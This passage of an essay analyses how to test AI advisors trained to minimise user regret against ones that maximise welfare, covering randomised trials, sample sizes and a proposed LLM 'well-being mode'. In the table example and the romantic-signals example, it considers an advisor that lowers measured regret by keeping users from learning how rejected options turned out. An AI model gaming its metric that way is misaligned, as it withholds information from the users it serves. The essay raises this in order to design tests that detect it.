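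Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research on changing preferences that developers should monitor and limit how AI systems shape what people want over time. They would allow changes that a person endorses on reflection, that rest on accurate beliefs and that do not come from manipulation. Outsiders can check the condition about beliefs, which makes it useful. Endorsement on reflection is weaker protection, since a system that has changed someone's values may also have changed what she endorses. Kanwal and Tran also point out that the way researchers ask about preferences helps to form them. A regret survey is therefore a small intervention, so every group in an experiment should receive the same survey.

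### Tests that could tell the targets apart

The most informative experiment would randomly assign users to an advisor trained either to minimize regret or to maximize welfare. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in how easy they are to please and how well their lives were going when they asked for advice. The experiment is ethical only for users who consent and are choosing between reasonable options.

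Besides following up once with everyone, the developer should randomly choose which users learn how their rejected option turned out. In the job example, suppose everyone follows the advice and feels one unit of regret for each unit they know they missed.

| Advisor and advice | Expected welfare before regret | Expected regret without news of the rejected option | Expected regret with news of the rejected option |
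|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-minimizing: stay | 50 | 0 | 21 |
| Welfare-maximizing: leave | 56 | 15 | 15 |

Without the news, the first advisor appears to have spared its users 15 units of regret. With the news, its users have 6 more units of regret than the others. If real results reversed like this, the developer would know that the advisor had been protecting users from information rather than from bad choices.

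News about the rejected option has to come after the choice, and participants should not know beforehand whether they will receive it, because people choose differently when they expect feedback. All participants would have to agree in advance that they might receive unwelcome news. The design also works only for decisions where somebody can find out how the rejected option turned out.

Someone other than the advisor should ask users about regret. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked the question than when a different computer did. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports that people are similarly polite to human interviewers, who get more positive and less varied answers when they ask about themselves than a third party would get. Less varied answers could make a good advisor and a bad one look alike.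 A chatbot that has spent weeks discussing someone's marriage may well receive more politeness than a computer from the 1990s. A developer can measure the effect by having the advisor survey a random half of the users and an independent researcher survey the rest.

Levitt's coin-toss experiment is a useful model for the follow-up. Before the toss, Levitt writes in his 2016 working paper, he invited people to name a friend or relative who could also answer the surveys, and about 30% did. These third parties let him check who had stopped replying and whether the others were telling the truth.

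Levitt found that people who made a change and were happy about it were especially likely to reply. This bias exaggerated the simple difference in happiness between people who changed and people who didn't, by about 10% after two months and 20% after six. It did not noticeably distort the comparison between people who flipped heads and people who flipped tails, which is a strong argument for random assignment. Levitt also considered whether people might convince themselves that a costly change had worked out, to avoid regretting it. He saw little evidence of this, because friends' ratings of the participants' happiness gave similar results, although the friends may have believed whatever the participants told them.

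An advisor is harder to study than a coin in one respect. To estimate how a change affected the people who made it because of the coin, Levitt used

effect of the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

This works only if the coin affects happiness solely through the choice. An advisor can also affect happiness by comforting users, frightening them or becoming a habit, and the formula would count those effects as effects of the choice. To isolate the effect of the choice, the developer could keep the advisor the same and randomize only its recommendation when it rates two options about equally.

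### How many people a test needs

Most such tests would have to be very large. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups and accepts a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. If *d* is the difference in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*².

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small but worthwhile for something as broad as life satisfaction, requires about 1,570 people per group.

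That figure assumes that the advice changes every user's choice. If it changes the choice of only one user in five, and each of those users gains 0.1 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups is 0.02. The test then needs about 39,000 people per group, or 25 times as many. If only half of them answer the final survey, the developer has to enroll twice that number.

One in five may be too high for major decisions. In Levitt's experiment, getting heads on a coin toss raised the share of people who made an important change by about 11 percentage points. At that rate, detecting the same gain would take about 130,000 people per group.

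Advice from a chatbot may influence people's decisions even less when their own money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI advice to the human advice, but neither had a detectable effect on their decisions. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

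Larger effects are much easier to detect. Levitt estimated that making an important change raised happiness after six months by about one standard deviation. Multiplied by 11 percentage points, this gives a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, which takes about 1,300 people per group to detect. His analysis of important decisions at six months had 2,874 people in total, which is just enough. But a study that can detect only very large effects tends to overestimate the ones it finds, so a developer shouldn't plan on an effect of this size.

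The developer can reduce the number of participants needed by running both advisors on every request and enrolling only the users to whom they would give different advice, since the others add only noise. Measuring life satisfaction before the conversation and adjusting for it also reduces the number. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.6, the requirement falls by 36%, from about 39,000 per group to 25,000. But testing whether news about the rejected option changes the gap between the advisors takes four groups instead of two, and twice as many people in each group to detect an effect of the same size.

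A company with millions of users could run such a trial, which would be very hard for a university laboratory. The results would be more credible if outside researchers assigned users to groups, sent the surveys and published the analysis plan beforehand.

### A well-being mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to use long-term outcomes like these. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, written for the machine learning conference ICML, they call on providers to offer at least one widely available mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding. The same four researchers also ran the study that found chatbots give nearly everyone the same supportive kind of advice.

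In the proposed mode, a user could choose a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks with her or a "coach" that challenges her. The system would explain any disagreement by citing evidence or her own goals, and she could always overrule it. Follow-up surveys days or weeks later would show whether the mode worked. The paper lists "reduced regret" first among its examples of long-term outcomes, followed by progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

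The paper suggests three kinds of training signal. The first takes the fewest resources and scores individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. For the second, a separate model could learn to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part, which would provide feedback before the outcome is known. The third takes the most resources. It compares whole conversations and ranks those that end in less regret or greater clarity higher.

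One of the paper's examples shows why it can help to wait before evaluating advice. A user keeps asking about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals, and the system keeps answering that the person is probably just busy. Each reply is comforting and may even be right, but after several weeks the user could think, "I wish I'd seen it sooner." No rating of a single reply would capture this regret. In this example, reducing regret would also improve the user's welfare, but it would not if the system learned to lower regret by keeping the user from finding out what the other person really felt.

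Critics could object that long-term outcomes are too noisy to train on. Anderson and colleagues concede that they are difficult to measure, but reply that developers already train on engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't make long-term outcomes less noisy. If it takes tens of thousands of people to compare two advisors, one user's regret score is very weak evidence of whether one conversation was good. Anderson and colleagues rightly suggest that developers first use follow-ups for evaluation, and train on them only after validating them. Developers may need to stay at the evaluation stage for a long time.

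Follow-up surveys also threaten privacy, because they connect a person's later life with what she told a chatbot about her marriage or her health. Anderson and colleagues answer that participation should be voluntary and that developers should collect as little as possible. Evaluation needs much less data than training. Without seeing any conversations, an outside researcher could record which advisor each person used and how she was doing a year later, then give the developer only group averages. The privacy objection to training on whole conversations is much stronger, because each conversation would have to be linked to its outcome.

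The paper answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can leave whenever they like. It acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer people, and asks for audits of those too. This is a good answer for a user who chooses a coach because she wants someone to argue with her. It is less convincing about the goal itself, because a user who switches on a "well-being mode" has not agreed to any particular balance between regret and the rest of her life unless the provider tells her what it is. The paper says that providers should disclose what each mode optimizes for, and this balance belongs in that disclosure.

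People who ask for a coach probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the mode. A provider could solve this by letting a random subset of those who sign up start several months before the others.

### Why regret needs its own score

Treating reduced regret as part of well-being is reasonable if the claim is that regret hurts. But a user who lies awake regretting her choice will probably already report lower life satisfaction and worse moods, so a developer who adds a regret score to a welfare score and trains on the total counts her pain twice.

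Somebody also has to decide how much regret counts in the total. Suppose the developer subtracts *w* points for each unit of regret. If the user hears nothing about the venture when she stays, the advice changes from leaving to staying once *w* exceeds 0.4. Which target the advice follows therefore depends on a number that the user never sees. If she could see it, she could set it herself, and a user who asks to be spared regret could choose a high one.

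News about the venture would also change whether the advice to stay looks good. At a *w* of 0.5, leaving scores 48.5, while staying scores 50 if she hears nothing and 39.5 on average if she hears how the company did. Separate scores would show the developer that the news had changed her regret but not the rest of her welfare.

More regret can be a sign of better advice. An advisor that tells users honestly about the options they turned down will cause some regret, but may help them choose better next time. That regret lowers the advisor's combined score immediately, while the benefit may not appear until the next decision, long after the last survey.

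Anderson and colleagues could accept this with a small change to their proposal. They already want training to treat helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and users' agency as distinct targets. They could add a separate score for regret and report it with what each user knew about the option she rejected.
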